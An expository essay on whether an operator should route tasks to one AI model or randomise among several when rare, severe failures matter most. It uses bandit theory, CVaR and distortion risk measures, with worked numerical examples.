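# Choosing one AI model or randomising among several when rare failures matter most

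## What it means to mix AI models at random

An organisation that uses AI models can usually choose among several, which fail in different ways. For example, one may fail often but mildly, while another fails rarely but badly. The operator, who decides which model handles each task, can compare the models and commit to the one that looks best, sending it every task. Alternatively, the operator can mix models by sending each task to one drawn at random with fixed probabilities, called weights. Both approaches differ from routing by request, where the operator looks at each task and picks a model to suit it. Some theorems favour mixing even though the random draw ignores the task. Whether they apply to an operator who worries mainly about rare, severe failures depends on definitions that are easy to confuse.

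The standard theory of such repeated choices is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, or arms. Each arm pays out according to its own probability distribution, which the gambler doesn't know, and each pull yields a payout and a little information about that arm only. Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018), in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, trace the learning algorithms for this problem back to a 1952 paper by Herbert Robbins. The gambler's regret is the gap between what a learning rule earns and what full knowledge of the distributions would earn. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved that this regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of pulls.

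In the classic problem the aim is the highest average payout, so a gambler with full knowledge would pull the best arm every time. Cassel and colleagues ask what happens when the aim is different. In their example of a drug trial, the drug with the best average results may cure most patients but kill a few, so a doctor who wants to limit deaths needs another measure.

For the operator, each AI model is an arm and each task is a pull. The basic theory assumes that an arm's distribution never changes and that one pull's result doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions idealise AI models. Within this theory, Cassel and colleagues define a "simple policy" as one that picks an arm using the same probabilities every time, whatever has happened before. Committing to one model is the special case in which its probability is 1, so the choice between committing and mixing is a matter of degree.

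### Two models and their mixture

Suppose each task gets a score, where higher is better and 0 means nothing went wrong. A score of −100 could represent, for example, a failure that takes 100 hours to repair. Model A scores −100 in 1% of tasks and 0 otherwise. Model B scores −30 in 10% of tasks and 0 otherwise. A fair coin toss decides which model gets each task.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B | 50/50 mixture |
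|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| −30 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 0 | 99% | 90% | 94.5% |

Every entry in the last column is the average of the two entries to its left. Mixing the models averages the probabilities but does not change the outcomes, so the −100 outcome is just as bad but half as likely as under A. The mixture can also fail in every way that either model can.

Diversification in finance, where most people's intuitions about spreading risk come from, works differently. Suppose A and B were assets that failed independently, and an investor put half the money in each. The investor would lose 65 in 0.1% of cases, 50 in 0.9%, 15 in 9.9% and nothing in the remaining 89.1%. A loss of 100 would be impossible because the investor holds only half of each asset. Wang and Wu (2022) note in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions* that averaging two random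 losses reduces variability, while throwing a die to decide between two distributions increases it. *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function* (2012) describes the second method as a compound lottery, a lottery whose prizes are lottery tickets, and notes that its result is a different random quantity from the weighted sum of the two originals. An operator who tosses a coin to choose one model for a task bears that model's whole loss if it fails, rather than half of each model's loss.

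Alternating between the models in a fixed order (A, B, A, B) gives the same long-run shares as tossing the coin, and so the same column of percentages.

### Turning a distribution into a number

To compare the columns, the operator needs a criterion, which is a rule that assigns each outcome distribution a single number to maximise. The familiar criterion is the mean, which is −1 for A, −3 for B and −2 for the mixture.

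Value at risk, or VaR, is the outcome at a chosen low percentile. At 5%, it is the lowest score at which the chance of doing that badly or worse reaches 5%. For B that is −30. For A it is 0, because A fails in only 1% of tasks and the fifth percentile falls among its successes. A's VaR at 5% therefore doesn't reflect its failures, which score −100, and would still be 0 if they scored −100,000.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, fixes this by averaging over the whole tail. Lower-tail CVaR at 5% is the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases. A's worst 5% consists of one percentage point at −100 and four points at 0, which average to −20. B's worst 5% are all −30. Cassel and colleagues express CVaR as the VaR at fraction a minus 1/a times the area under F to the left of that VaR, where F is the cumulative distribution function and F(x) is the probability of an outcome of x or less. For A,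 the VaR is 0 and the area is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the CVaR is 0 − 1/0.05 = −20.

Which model is safer depends on the fraction of worst outcomes being compared. At 5%, A (−20) beats B (−30). At 1%, A's tail consists entirely of −100s, so B wins by 70 points. The two models tie at one thirtieth, or about 3.3%.

All these criteria belong to one family. Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-centric Bandits*, build their theory on it, and for outcomes that are never negative it has a short formula:

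U_h(F) = ∫ h(1 − F(x)) dx, for x running from 0 upwards.

The probability of doing better than x is 1 − F(x). The distortion function h changes how much this probability counts by converting it to another number, with h(0) = 0. When h(u) = u, the formula gives the ordinary mean, in which each level x counts in proportion to the probability of exceeding it.

The running example has negative scores, but adding 100 to everything fixes that. B then scores 70 in 10% of tasks and 100 in the rest. It gets past every level below 70 for certain and past every level between 70 and 100 with probability 0.9, so its value is 70·h(1) + 30·h(0.9). A's value is 100·h(0.99). The mixture's is 70·h(0.995) + 30·h(0.945). With h(u) = u these come to 97, 99 and 98, and taking the 100 off again returns the means above. (The general formula has a second integral to handle negative outcomes directly. Tatlı, Mukherjee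 and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Bandits*, an earlier conference paper on the same theory, keep to positive outcomes and call the extension straightforward.)

| Criterion | h(u) | Model A | Model B | 50/50 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | u | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| VaR at 5% | 0 up to u = 0.95, then 1 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Lower-tail CVaR at 5% | max(0, (u − 0.95)/0.05) | −20 | −30 | −37 |
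| Gini deviation | u(1 − u) | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1.91 |

The Gini deviation measures spread as half the expected gap between two independent draws from the distribution. Maximising it means preferring results that vary. This goal fits the formula as well as the others do, though it is an odd one for an AI model.

### Where a mixture's score can fall

A graph can show the criterion's value for each share of tasks sent to model A, from none at the left to all at the right. The curve's left end is model B's score, and its right end is A's. The height of a straight line between the two ends is the average of the two scores, weighted by the share of tasks each model receives.

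As the mixing probability varies, the mean follows the straight line between the two models' scores. A criterion is *convex in mixtures* if its curve never rises above that line, for any pair of distributions, and *concave in mixtures* if it never drops below. It is *quasiconvex in mixtures* if the curve never rises above the higher of its two ends, though it may rise above the line. A mixture beats both models only if the curve rises above both ends, which convexity and quasiconvexity rule out. Concavity allows this but doesn't guarantee it.

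Lower-tail CVaR is convex in the mixing proportions, so a random mixture can score below the average of its models' scores. In this example the average is −25, but the mixture scores −37, worse than either model alone. The worst 5% of A's cases include four percentage points of zeros. In the mixture, B's −30s replace those zeros, while some of A's −100s remain. If an operator starts with B and moves tasks to A one by one, the 5% tail gets steadily worse until five ninths of the tasks have moved, then improves. The investor with half of each asset has a 5% CVaR of −22.3, which is better than the −25 average.

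VaR is quasiconvex but not convex, as Wang and Wu point out for percentiles in general. If the level is 6% instead of 5%, A still scores 0 and B still scores −30, but the mixture fails in only 5.5% of tasks, so its VaR is 0. That is well above the average of the two models' scores, −15, and no better than A's score.

The Gini deviation is concave, so the mixture's value of 1.91 is slightly above the midpoint of 1.845, though still below B's 2.7. For other pairs of models, a mixture can have a higher Gini deviation than either model alone, and the theorems in favour of mixtures build on such cases.

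### Which tail CVaR averages

Tatlı and colleagues list CVaR with the distortion function h(u) = min(u/(1 − α), 1). Because the outcomes in their bandits are rewards to be maximised, this function averages the *best* 1 − α of outcomes, which can mislead an operator worried about rare failures. In the running example, model A, model B and the mixture all get a perfect score of 0 when α = 0.95. When α = 0.05, A scores 0 and B scores about −1.6, but the function still leaves out the worst 5% of outcomes, which are the ones the operator would want to look at.

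The formula is correct in the work it comes from, where the outcome is a loss to be minimised. The largest values are then the worst ones, so an average over the top of the distribution is an average over the worst outcomes. Switching between losses and rewards also reverses the terminology. *Risk sharing, measuring variability, and distortion riskmetrics* (2023) calls an agent risk averse when h is concave, while Wang and Wu, following the opposite convention, tie strong risk aversion to an h that is increasing and convex. Both cite the same 1987 article by the economist Menahem Yaari, and their definitions are consistent because, when h(1) = 1, replacing h(u) by 1 − h(1 − u) translates between losses and rewards.

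When higher scores are better, the distortion function for the average of the worst fraction a is

h(u) = max(0, (u − (1 − a))/a).

The function stays at zero until u reaches 1 − a and then rises in a straight line to 1, so it is convex. The reward-maximising version in Tatlı and colleagues rises first and then goes flat, so it is concave. The theorems on mixtures depend on whether the function is convex or concave, so copying the wrong line from a table of risk measures can reverse the conclusion.

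Tatlı and colleagues say late in the paper that their framework specialises to the "risk-seeking viewpoint". A reader could easily miss this because the paper opens with clinical trials and autonomous control, where an arm with a slightly lower mean and far fewer catastrophes may be preferable. They also describe the CVaR used by Cassel and colleagues as a risk-seeking objective. That is hard to reconcile with the formula Cassel and colleagues print, which averages the lowest rewards, because maximising that average, as they intend, guards against bad results.

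### Single tasks, totals and scenarios

Even with the formula settled, an operator can apply a criterion to three different things.

The bandit papers apply it to the *pooled outcomes* of single tasks. This means combining the results of all tasks, recording what fraction of them lies at or below each score, and evaluating that distribution. All the figures so far for A, B and their mixture are calculated this way. Pooling discards the information about which results arrived together.

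An operator who could go bankrupt may care about the *total* over many tasks instead. Suppose model A receives 100 tasks and has a 1% chance of failing each one. If its failures are independent, there is a 37% chance of no failures and less than a 2% chance of four or more. If all its failures come from one shared cause that affects either all 100 tasks or none, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of losing 10,000. The expected total is −100 in both cases, and the odds for any single task are the same, so a criterion based only on those odds gives both cases the same rating despite their very different risks of a large loss. When tasks are split between A and B, the operator's total also averages over the two models, as an investor's return averages over several assets. How much this helps depends on whether the two models fail together.

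The third possibility is the *expected result in each scenario*, where a scenario is a state of the world, unknown in advance, that determines how every model performs. The operator calculates the average result in each scenario and then applies a cautious rule across scenarios, such as looking only at the worst. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, illustrate this with a version of Ellsberg's urn, a classic puzzle about unknown probabilities. An urn holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws a ball, loses a dollar if the colours match and wins a dollar if they don't. Whichever colour the player names, the worst scenario is an urn containing only that colour, which guarantees a loss. But if the player names red with probability p, and blue otherwise, the expected result in the worst scenario is −2|p − ½| dollars.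 If the player chooses by tossing a fair coin, p is ½ and the expected result is zero whatever the urn contains.

Delage and colleagues find that most standard risk measures give no reason to randomise when the distributions are known, and that under unknown distributions any measure averse to that ignorance, given a mild continuity condition, favours a random choice in some problem. The two findings are compatible because the cautious rule in the second case compares whole scenarios. (Their measures are risks to be minimised, so the property they call "mixture-quasiconcave" is quasiconvexity in mixtures on the scale used here.)

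Much of the disagreement about whether randomising reduces risk comes from people not saying which of the three they mean. In the urn example, tossing the coin is worth a dollar to the player if we measure the worst scenario's expected result, but nothing if we measure the CVaR of a single play. The player still loses a dollar half the time, so the worst 5% of plays all lose a dollar.

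## The case for committing to the best model

Tossing a coin between models A and B halves the number of −100s compared with using A alone, but using B alone eliminates them. If halving the −100s is worth accepting B's frequent smaller failures on half the tasks, then eliminating them should be worth accepting those failures on every task. If halving them isn't worth that, the operator may as well stay with A.

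This argument holds exactly whenever the criterion is an average over tasks, such as the mean score or expected utility. To calculate expected utility, the operator converts each score into a number for how good or bad it is, then averages those numbers. The operator can choose a conversion that weights severe failures as heavily as they like. Suppose the harm of a failure is the square of its size, so that a −100 does 10,000 points of harm and a −30 does 900. Model A then does 100 points of harm per task on average, B does 90 and the mixture does 95. Each task moved from A to B reduces the expected harm by the same 10 points, so using B for every task does less harm on average than any mixture.

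CVaR depends only on the worst few percent of the operator's pooled results, so the effect of moving one task to another model depends on where the other tasks go. This dependence makes blending models worse.

### A proof for CVaR

There is a second way to calculate lower-tail CVaR, which Cassel and colleagues use to show that it is convex in mixtures. For the worst fraction a of tasks,

CVaR = the maximum over c of: c − E[(c − X)⁺]/a.

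Here X is the score on a random task, c is any cut-off, and (c − X)⁺ is the shortfall below the cut-off, which is zero when the score is above it. E is the average over tasks. The proof that no mixture beats the best model has four steps.

1. *The formula gives the tail average.* Raising c by one small unit adds one unit to the first term and F(c)/a units to the penalty, where F(c) is the share of tasks scoring c or less. Raising c therefore helps until that share reaches a, and hurts afterwards. The best cut-off is therefore the VaR, and putting it in gives the earlier formula for CVaR.
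2. *With c fixed, the expression is linear.* It is a constant minus an average over tasks, so a mixture's value is the weighted average of its models' values.
3. *No model's value at a fixed c is higher than its CVaR*, because the CVaR is its value at its own best cut-off. So at any given c, the mixture's value is at most the weighted average of its models' CVaRs.
4. *This holds for every c*, including the best one for the mixture. So the mixture's CVaR is at most the weighted average of the models' CVaRs, which is at most the CVaR of the best model.

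The last two steps work for any maximum of linear functions, which is why such a maximum is always convex. The proof doesn't depend on the number of models, the fraction a or the shape of the distributions, as long as the average shortfall is finite. (It may look odd for a cautious criterion to contain a maximum. The maximum only locates the tail, and the operator doesn't get to choose c.)

For the worst 5% of tasks, the values are:

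| Cut-off | Model A | Model B | 50/50 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = −30 | −44 | −30 | −37 |
| c = 0 | −20 | −60 | −40 |
| Each column's best (the CVaR) | −20 | −30 | −37 |

At either cut-off, the mixture's value is exactly halfway between A's and B's. But the best cut-off is 0 for A and −30 for B, and the mixture has to use a single cut-off. Its CVaR is therefore −37, lower than the −25 average of A's and B's CVaRs.

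The same 12-point difference can be calculated from the individual tasks. B fails in 10% of tasks, so its own 5% tail includes only half of its failures. In the pooled tail, some of B's remaining failures replace A's perfect scores. These extra scores of −30 make up 40% of the pooled tail, and 40% of 30 is 12.

Mixing can make results worse even when the operator has no preference between the models. When scored on the worst thirtieth of tasks, A and B tie at −30, but a coin-toss mixture of the two scores −40.5.

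Switching only some tasks to a safer model can also make the worst results worse on average. A averages −50 on its worst 2% of tasks and B averages −30, so B is safer. Suppose an operator using A moves a tenth of the tasks to B as a precaution. The worst 2% now average −60. They include fewer −100s than before, but −30s have replaced enough perfect scores to lower the average. Moving all the tasks would have raised it to −30.

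### Convex distortion functions

CVaR belongs to a larger family of measures for which committing is always best. Tatlı and colleagues proved that if the distortion function h is convex and every model has a finite value, no mixture has a higher value than the best single model. The theorem compares the distributions directly, so it doesn't need a long run of tasks, unlike some of the bandit results below.

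To see why it holds, we can take the score levels one at a time. The mixture's probability of exceeding any level x is the weighted average of the models' probabilities. A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values, so at each level the function's value for the mixture is at most the weighted average of its values for the models. Adding up the levels preserves this inequality.

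In the running example, with 100 added to every score to avoid negative numbers, the CVaR function gives a model full credit for a level it exceeds with certainty and no credit for a level it exceeds with a probability of 95% or less. At levels below 70, A gets a credit of 0.8 and B gets 1. The mixture gets the average, 0.9, so mixing loses nothing there. Between 70 and 100, A still gets 0.8 but B gets 0. The mixture exceeds those levels with a probability of only 94.5%, so it gets 0 instead of the average, 0.4. Losing 0.4 of the credit over 30 points is again a loss of 12 points.

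A convex h is a form of pessimism. For example, h(u) = u² gives the expected value of the worse of two independent tasks, because the probability that both exceed a given level is the square of the probability that one does. On this criterion, model A scores −1.99, B scores −5.70 and the mixture scores −3.91, slightly below the −3.85 average of A and B.

Tatlı and colleagues show that if all failures are equally bad, so that every model's results take the same two values, any increasing h favours a single model, even if h isn't convex. The models then differ only in how often they fail, so the one with the lowest failure rate is best. Within this family, mixing can do better only when failures differ in severity or when h decreases somewhere, as it does for the Gini deviation.

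### Seven common criteria

Some risk criteria don't use a distortion function. Cassel and colleagues classify a range of criteria by their shape in mixtures, and the table shows seven of them applied to models A and B.

| Criterion | Calculation | Shape in mixtures | Model A | Model B | 50/50 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average score | linear | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Expected utility | average of −(score²) | linear | −100 | −90 | −95 |
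| Entropic risk | −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)], with θ = 0.05 | convex | −18.1 | −6.0 | −13.0 |
| Mean-variance | mean − 0.2 × variance | convex | −20.8 | −19.2 | −20.2 |
| Sharpe ratio | (mean − r)/standard deviation, with r = −5 | quasiconvex | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| VaR at 5% | score at the fifth percentile | quasiconvex | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Lower-tail CVaR at 5% | average of the worst 5% | convex | −20 | −30 | −37 |

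A wins on four criteria and B on three. They disagree about which model is best, but the mixture never wins.

Entropic risk and mean-variance penalise mixing for different reasons. Entropic risk averages an exponential penalty and then takes the negative logarithm, which is a convex function. Mean-variance penalises mixing because pooling two models with different means adds the variance between the models to the variance within them. A's variance is 99 and B's is 81, which average 90, but the mixture's variance is 91.

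If each model scores v or worse on at least 5% of tasks, any mixture of them does too, so the mixture's VaR can't be above v.

The Sharpe ratio measures how far the mean exceeds a minimum acceptable level r per unit of standard deviation. The mixture's score of 0.314 is slightly above the average of 0.312, which is possible because the ratio is only quasiconvex. Cassel and colleagues restrict the ratio to models whose mean is at least r. Without this restriction, it can favour a mixture that is worse than one of its models. Suppose r is 0, one model always scores −1 and the other always scores −2. Their formula adds a small constant, here 0.01, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The models' ratios are then −10 and −20, but a coin toss between them gets −2.9, even though it never does better than the first model on any task. When the numerator is negative, a larger standard deviation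 brings the ratio closer to zero, so more variation improves the score. An operator who scores perfect work as 0 and sets r to 0 will run into this problem, and should change the criterion rather than start mixing models.

### Plans that respond to results

The alternatives to committing so far have been mixtures with fixed weights, but an operator could also change models in response to results, for example by leaving a model after its first bad failure. Cassel and colleagues cover these plans too in their Theorem 1, where the operator applies the criterion to all the results so far after each task. They judge a plan by the lowest value that the criterion keeps returning to in the long run, averaged over chance.

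By the theorem, if the criterion is *stable*, some plan with fixed weights does at least as well in the long run as any other plan, including plans that respond to results. If the criterion is also quasiconvex, one such plan sends every task to a single model.

Stability requires that the criterion change continuously as the weights change, and that each model's record converge to its true distribution as results accumulate, closely enough for the criterion in question. CVaR is stable if it is finite for every model. VaR can jump when the weights change slightly, so it isn't always stable, but Cassel and colleagues prove separately that one model is enough for VaR.

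The proof uses the fact that the overall record is an average of the models' individual records, weighted by the share of tasks each model has received. These shares may never settle, because the plan could keep switching between models. But they always lie between 0 and 1, so there is an infinite sequence of times along which they converge to fixed values. Along that sequence, the record of any model that keeps receiving tasks approaches its true distribution, and the share of any model that stops receiving them approaches zero. The overall record therefore approaches a mixture of the true distributions, and quasiconvexity means that no mixture has a higher value than the best model.

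However a plan adjusts to its results, over a long enough run it amounts to a choice of what share of the tasks each model gets. This assumes that the results are independent and that their distributions never change.

### Whether any sensible criterion escapes

How much the theorem matters depends on how many risk criteria are quasiconvex. In 2018, Cassel and colleagues said they had found no known risk criterion outside the linear, convex and quasiconvex classes. In the revised version of the paper, *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives* (2023), Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi assumed that no mixture beats the best arm. They acknowledged a potential loss of generality but "could not find any interesting performance measure that violates this inequality".

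That remark describes a search by experts and doesn't prove that no such measure exists. The Gini deviation is a counterexample, so the remark is true only if we don't count that measure as interesting. Excluding it seems fair for an operator who wants to avoid severe failures.

In the revised paper, Cassel and colleagues also name some criteria that their results don't cover. One is maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a previous peak, which depends on the order of results and so isn't a function of the pooled distribution. Others are certain distortion risk measures and cumulative prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people give too much weight to small probabilities. These depend only on the pooled distribution, but they fail some of the paper's technical requirements. The theorem from Tatlı and colleagues fills part of this gap, because it covers every convex distortion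 function that gives finite values.

### When there are only a few tasks

Theorem 1 is about the long run, and with a small number of tasks the best plan may switch between models. Cassel and colleagues illustrate this with CVaR for two tasks and a fraction below one half. The worst fraction then consists of the lower of the two results, so the operator wants to maximise the expected lower result.

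A small change to the running example shows how switching can help. Suppose A scores −100 in 2.9% of tasks instead of 1%, so that its mean is −2.9 and B's is still −3. If both tasks go to A, the expected lower result is −5.72. If both go to B, it is −5.70. The best plan is to give B the first task and choose the model for the second based on B's score. If B scores −30, the second task can't improve the lower result, and A might bring it down to −100, so B should get the second task too. If B scores 0, A should get the second task because it has the better mean. This plan has an expected lower result of −5.61.

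(Cassel and colleagues say that the best plan starts with the arm that has the highest mean. This example shows that it doesn't have to, since B has the lower mean. Their broader point, that the best plan may use more than one arm, still stands.)

The exception doesn't support random mixing, because the gain in that example came from responding to the first result. Tossing a coin for each of the two tasks gives −5.76, which is worse than committing to either model. Cassel and colleagues judge a plan over a fixed number of tasks by the expected value of the criterion on the final record. A plan that uses coin tosses is equivalent to choosing at random among several plans that don't, so its value is an average of theirs, and at least one of them does as well or better.

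The advantage of responding also fades as the number of tasks, T, grows. Cassel and colleagues show that, for CVaR, the most any plan can gain over committing shrinks at least as fast as √(log T/T), or at least as fast as log T/T if the scores are spread smoothly around the relevant percentile. Models A and B have only two possible scores each, so only the slower rate applies to them.

Over 100 tasks, the worst 5% means the worst five results, and the scores are already close to their long-run values. With the original A, which fails in 1% of tasks, the expected average of the worst five is −20.0 for A, −29.8 for B and −33.1 for the coin toss. The coin toss is still worse than either model. It does better than its long-run score of −37 because the number of failures varies, and runs with few failures leave some perfect scores among the worst five.

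### Finding the best model

All of this assumes that the operator knows the distributions. An operator who doesn't must learn which model is best by using the models. The single-model result makes this easier, because the operator only has to find the best model on a short list, whereas the weights of a mixture can take infinitely many values.

Cassel and colleagues propose a learning rule called U-UCB, short for upper confidence bound applied to a criterion U. It first gives each model one task. Before every later task, it calculates an index for each model, in two parts:

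index = criterion applied to the model's own record + bonus.

The bonus shrinks as the model receives more tasks and grows slowly with the total number of tasks. The next task goes to the model with the highest index. A model can get a task either because its record is good or because its record is too short to rule it out as the best. As the records lengthen, the bonuses no longer offset the real differences between models, and the weaker models receive tasks less often.

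For CVaR, the bonus is proportional to the larger of s and s², where s = √(log t/n), t is the number of tasks so far and n is the number the model has received. While n is small, s² is larger, so the rule explores more at the start than the usual version for the mean. The bonus also includes a factor of at least 1/a, where a is the fraction of tasks in the tail. This factor is at least 20 for the worst 5% of tasks and 100 for the worst 1%. A small sample contains few results from the tail, so telling two models' tails apart takes many more tasks than telling their means apart.

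With K models and T tasks, U-UCB's regret is at most of order K² log(KT)/T for quasiconvex criteria that meet the smoothness conditions, and of order √(K² log(KT)/T) for those that meet only the weaker conditions. This regret is divided by the number of tasks, so the faster rate corresponds to the logarithmic growth of total regret in the classic bandit problem. Cassel and colleagues suspect that a finer analysis could reduce K² to K log K or even K.

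Tatlı and colleagues, whose rules can also learn mixtures, acknowledge that their guarantees may be weaker than U-UCB's on some criteria where a single model is best. An operator with a convex criterion who uses one of these rules may therefore accept a weaker guarantee for the ability to learn mixtures, even though a mixture can never improve the result. However, U-UCB's bonus sends tasks to models with short records, so the operator may discover a model's −100s only when they occur.

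## The case for mixing when the criterion rewards variety

If the distortion function h is convex, mixing never beats committing to the best single model. If h is concave, averaging the models' chances of exceeding each score level gives a value at least as high as the average of the models' own values, and sometimes higher. Tatlı and colleagues proved that for every strictly concave h, there is a set of models for which some mixture scores strictly higher than any model alone. Their proof constructs such a set in three steps.

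1. *Give each model a simple distribution.* A model scores a guaranteed minimum c plus a random bonus, which follows an exponential distribution with average b. Its value under the criterion is then c·h(1) + b·H, where H is a constant that depends only on h.
2. *Make the models tie.* If h(1) is positive, a model with a lower minimum can make up for it with a larger average bonus. If h(1) = 0, as it is for measures of spread, the minimum doesn't count, so the models can share one b and differ in c.
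3. *Mix them.* Wherever the models have different chances of exceeding a level, strict concavity puts the mixture above the weighted average of the models. Adding up the levels puts the mixture above the value on which the models tied.

The theorem says that such models exist, not that any given pair will behave this way.

With the strictly concave function h(u) = 1 − (1 − u)², the value of a model or mixture is the expected score on the *better* of two independent tasks. Suppose a steady model always scores 1, and a long shot scores 10 in 5% of tasks and 0 in the rest. The steady model's value is 1 and the long shot's is 0.975, but choosing between them by coin toss for each task is worth 1.22. This is higher because half the time the two tasks go to different models. The better score is then 10 with 5% probability and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.45.

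This criterion suits an operator who requests two answers to the same question and keeps the better one, assuming it is possible to tell which is better. Asking each model once gives the 1.45 every time, so that operator should do this rather than choose models by coin toss.

### Gini deviation and the ideal failure rate

The main example in Tatlı and colleagues is the Gini deviation, with h(u) = u(1 − u). Suppose a model scores 1 when it succeeds at a task and 0 when it fails. The score of a model with success rate p exceeds every level between 0 and 1 with probability p, so its Gini deviation is p(1 − p). A mixture with overall success rate m has a Gini deviation of m(1 − m), which is highest when m is one half.

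If one model succeeds in 40% of tasks and another in 90%, their values are 0.24 and 0.09. To reach an overall success rate of 50%, the operator needs a weight w on the weaker model such that

0.4w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.5,

which gives w = 0.8. Sending 80% of tasks to the weaker model and 20% to the stronger one raises the value to 0.25, higher than either model's. The mixture fails in half of all tasks, while the stronger model, which the criterion ranks last, fails in a tenth.

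Mixing wins here only because the two success rates lie on either side of one half. If both models succeed more than half the time, the criterion commits to the less reliable one. (Tatlı and colleagues state their result for success rates p and 1 − p with equal weights. At p = ½ the two models are identical and mixing gains nothing, but their proof uses rates on opposite sides of one half.)

They name three other criteria that can favour mixtures when tasks either succeed or fail. The table applies all four criteria to the same two models.

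| Criterion | h(u) | What it measures | Ideal success rate | 40% model | 90% model | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini deviation | u(1 − u) | half the average gap between two results | 50% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Mean-median deviation | min(u, 1 − u) | average distance from the median | 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Inter-ES range | 2 min(u, 1 − u) | average of the best half minus average of the worst half | 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
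| Wang's right-tail deviation | √u − u | spread, with more weight on the upper tail | 25% | 0.23 | 0.05 | none beats the 40% model |

ES stands for expected shortfall, another name for CVaR. The inter-ES range can compare tails of other sizes, but Tatlı and colleagues compare the two halves of the distribution, which makes it exactly twice the mean-median deviation. Neither function is *strictly* concave, because their graphs consist of straight lines, so the theorem doesn't cover them and the result for success and failure doesn't depend on it. Under Wang's right-tail deviation, a mixture can win only if a model succeeds less than a quarter of the time.

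All four criteria are highest at a success rate well below 100%, and a model that never fails scores 0 on each. This is why they can favour a mixture even when all failures are equally bad, which no increasing h can do.

Tatlı and colleagues suggest two uses for criteria that reward spread. The first is volatility trading, though this probably doesn't call for mixing. A trader buys a straddle, a pair of options that pays more the further an index moves from its current price in either direction. The payoff depends on the distance from a price fixed in advance, so the expected payoff is an ordinary average, and the best single index is at least as good as any mixture. Measures of spread differ because they use distances from the mixture's own centre or between its own results, and mixing changes both.

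Their second use is in patrols that protect wildlife or airports, where predictable routes help an adversary. Randomising makes sense here, but the variety that matters is in the routes, not in the results. If two routes have the same distribution of results, alternating between them leaves the Gini deviation of the results unchanged, even if it makes the patrols harder to predict. The benefit comes from how the adversary responds to the pattern, and the basic bandit model has no adversary.

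### Adding spread or subtracting it

An operator worried about severe failures would normally want less spread. One way to express this is to subtract a multiple of the Gini deviation from the mean. With a multiple λ, the distortion function becomes

h(u) = u − λu(1 − u) = (1 − λ)u + λu²,

which is convex for any positive λ, so committing is best. With λ = 1 it is u², the expected value of the worse of two tasks.

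Adding the Gini deviation instead of subtracting it gives (1 + λ)u − λu², which is concave. Tatlı and colleagues include this function in their tables as the "quadratic" criterion. With λ = 1, it is the expected value of the better of two tasks. The two criteria differ only in whether spread counts for or against a model, which determines whether a mixture can beat the best single model.

The same is true of the other three measures, because subtracting a concave function from u leaves a convex one. An operator who ignores the mean and only minimises spread should also commit to one model, because the negative of a concave function is convex. More generally, Wang and Wu's condition for strong risk aversion requires h to be convex, so under any strongly risk-averse criterion in this family, no mixture is better than the best single model.

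Tatlı and colleagues nevertheless motivate their framework with an arm that avoids catastrophes. Their earlier paper starts from investors who pursue the highest expected return and suffer rare, heavy losses. Both examples are reasons to choose one option over another, but the criteria that favour mixtures don't lead to that choice.

Suppose a dependable model always scores −2. Model A has a better mean, −1, but scores −100 in 1% of tasks. Averaged over the worst 5% of tasks, the dependable model scores −2 and A scores −20. If the criterion is instead the Gini deviation, with higher values preferred, the dependable model scores 0 and A scores 0.99. The best mixture on that criterion scores 1.11 and sends about 75% of tasks to A, the model the operator was trying to avoid.

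### Averaging the best outcomes

CVaR can also favour a mixture if it averages the wrong tail, such as the best 10% of tasks. The distortion function is then h(u) = min(u/0.1, 1), which is concave.

The steady model's best 10% are all 1s. The long shot scores 10 in 5% of tasks, so its best 10% are half 10s and half 0s, with an average of 5. Moving a few tasks from the long shot to the steady model replaces some of those 0s with 1s but also loses a few 10s. If q is the share of tasks that go to the long shot, the average of the best 10% is 1 + 4.5q until q reaches 18/19, or about 94.7%. At that share, the best 10% contain no 0s and the average is 5.26. Above it, the best 10% include 0s again, and the average falls to 5 when every task goes to the long shot.

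| Criterion | Steady model | Long shot | Mixture with 94.7% on the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best 10% | 1 | 5 | 5.26 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture scores 0 in exactly 90% of tasks, and none of those tasks count towards the first criterion. An operator who used that criterion to guard against bad results would choose the mixture, even though the steady model never fails.

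Tatlı and colleagues list this form of CVaR among the criteria for which a single arm is best, but their tables cover only tasks that succeed or fail. The example above has three possible scores, which is enough for a mixture to do better than any single arm.

### Overweighting rare events

Some distortion functions are concave in one part and convex in another. Tatlı and colleagues discuss the inverted-S function,

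h(u) = exp(−(−ln u)^β),

which they connect with prospect theory. When β is below 1, the function exaggerates small probabilities at both ends of the scale. With β = 0.5, a 1% chance of an exceptionally good result counts as 11.7%, and a 1% chance of an exceptionally bad one counts as 9.5%. This looks like a promising criterion for someone who fears rare failures and wants a reason to mix.

For β below 1, h is concave when u is below 1/e (about 37%) and convex when u is above it. If every model has more than a 37% chance of exceeding a level, all their probabilities fall in the convex part, so mixing can't add value at that level. Any gain must come from levels that at least one model exceeds less than 37% of the time, which are unusually good results for that model.

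Rare failures belong to the convex part, because a model that seldom fails nearly always performs above the levels where failures occur. We can see the difference by replacing each rare failure in the running example with an equally large and equally rare success.

| Scores other than 0 | Model A | Model B | 50/50 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures: A scores −100 in 1% of tasks, B scores −30 in 10% | −9.5 | −8.3 | −11.1 |
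| Successes: A scores 100 in 1% of tasks, B scores 30 in 10% | 11.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 |

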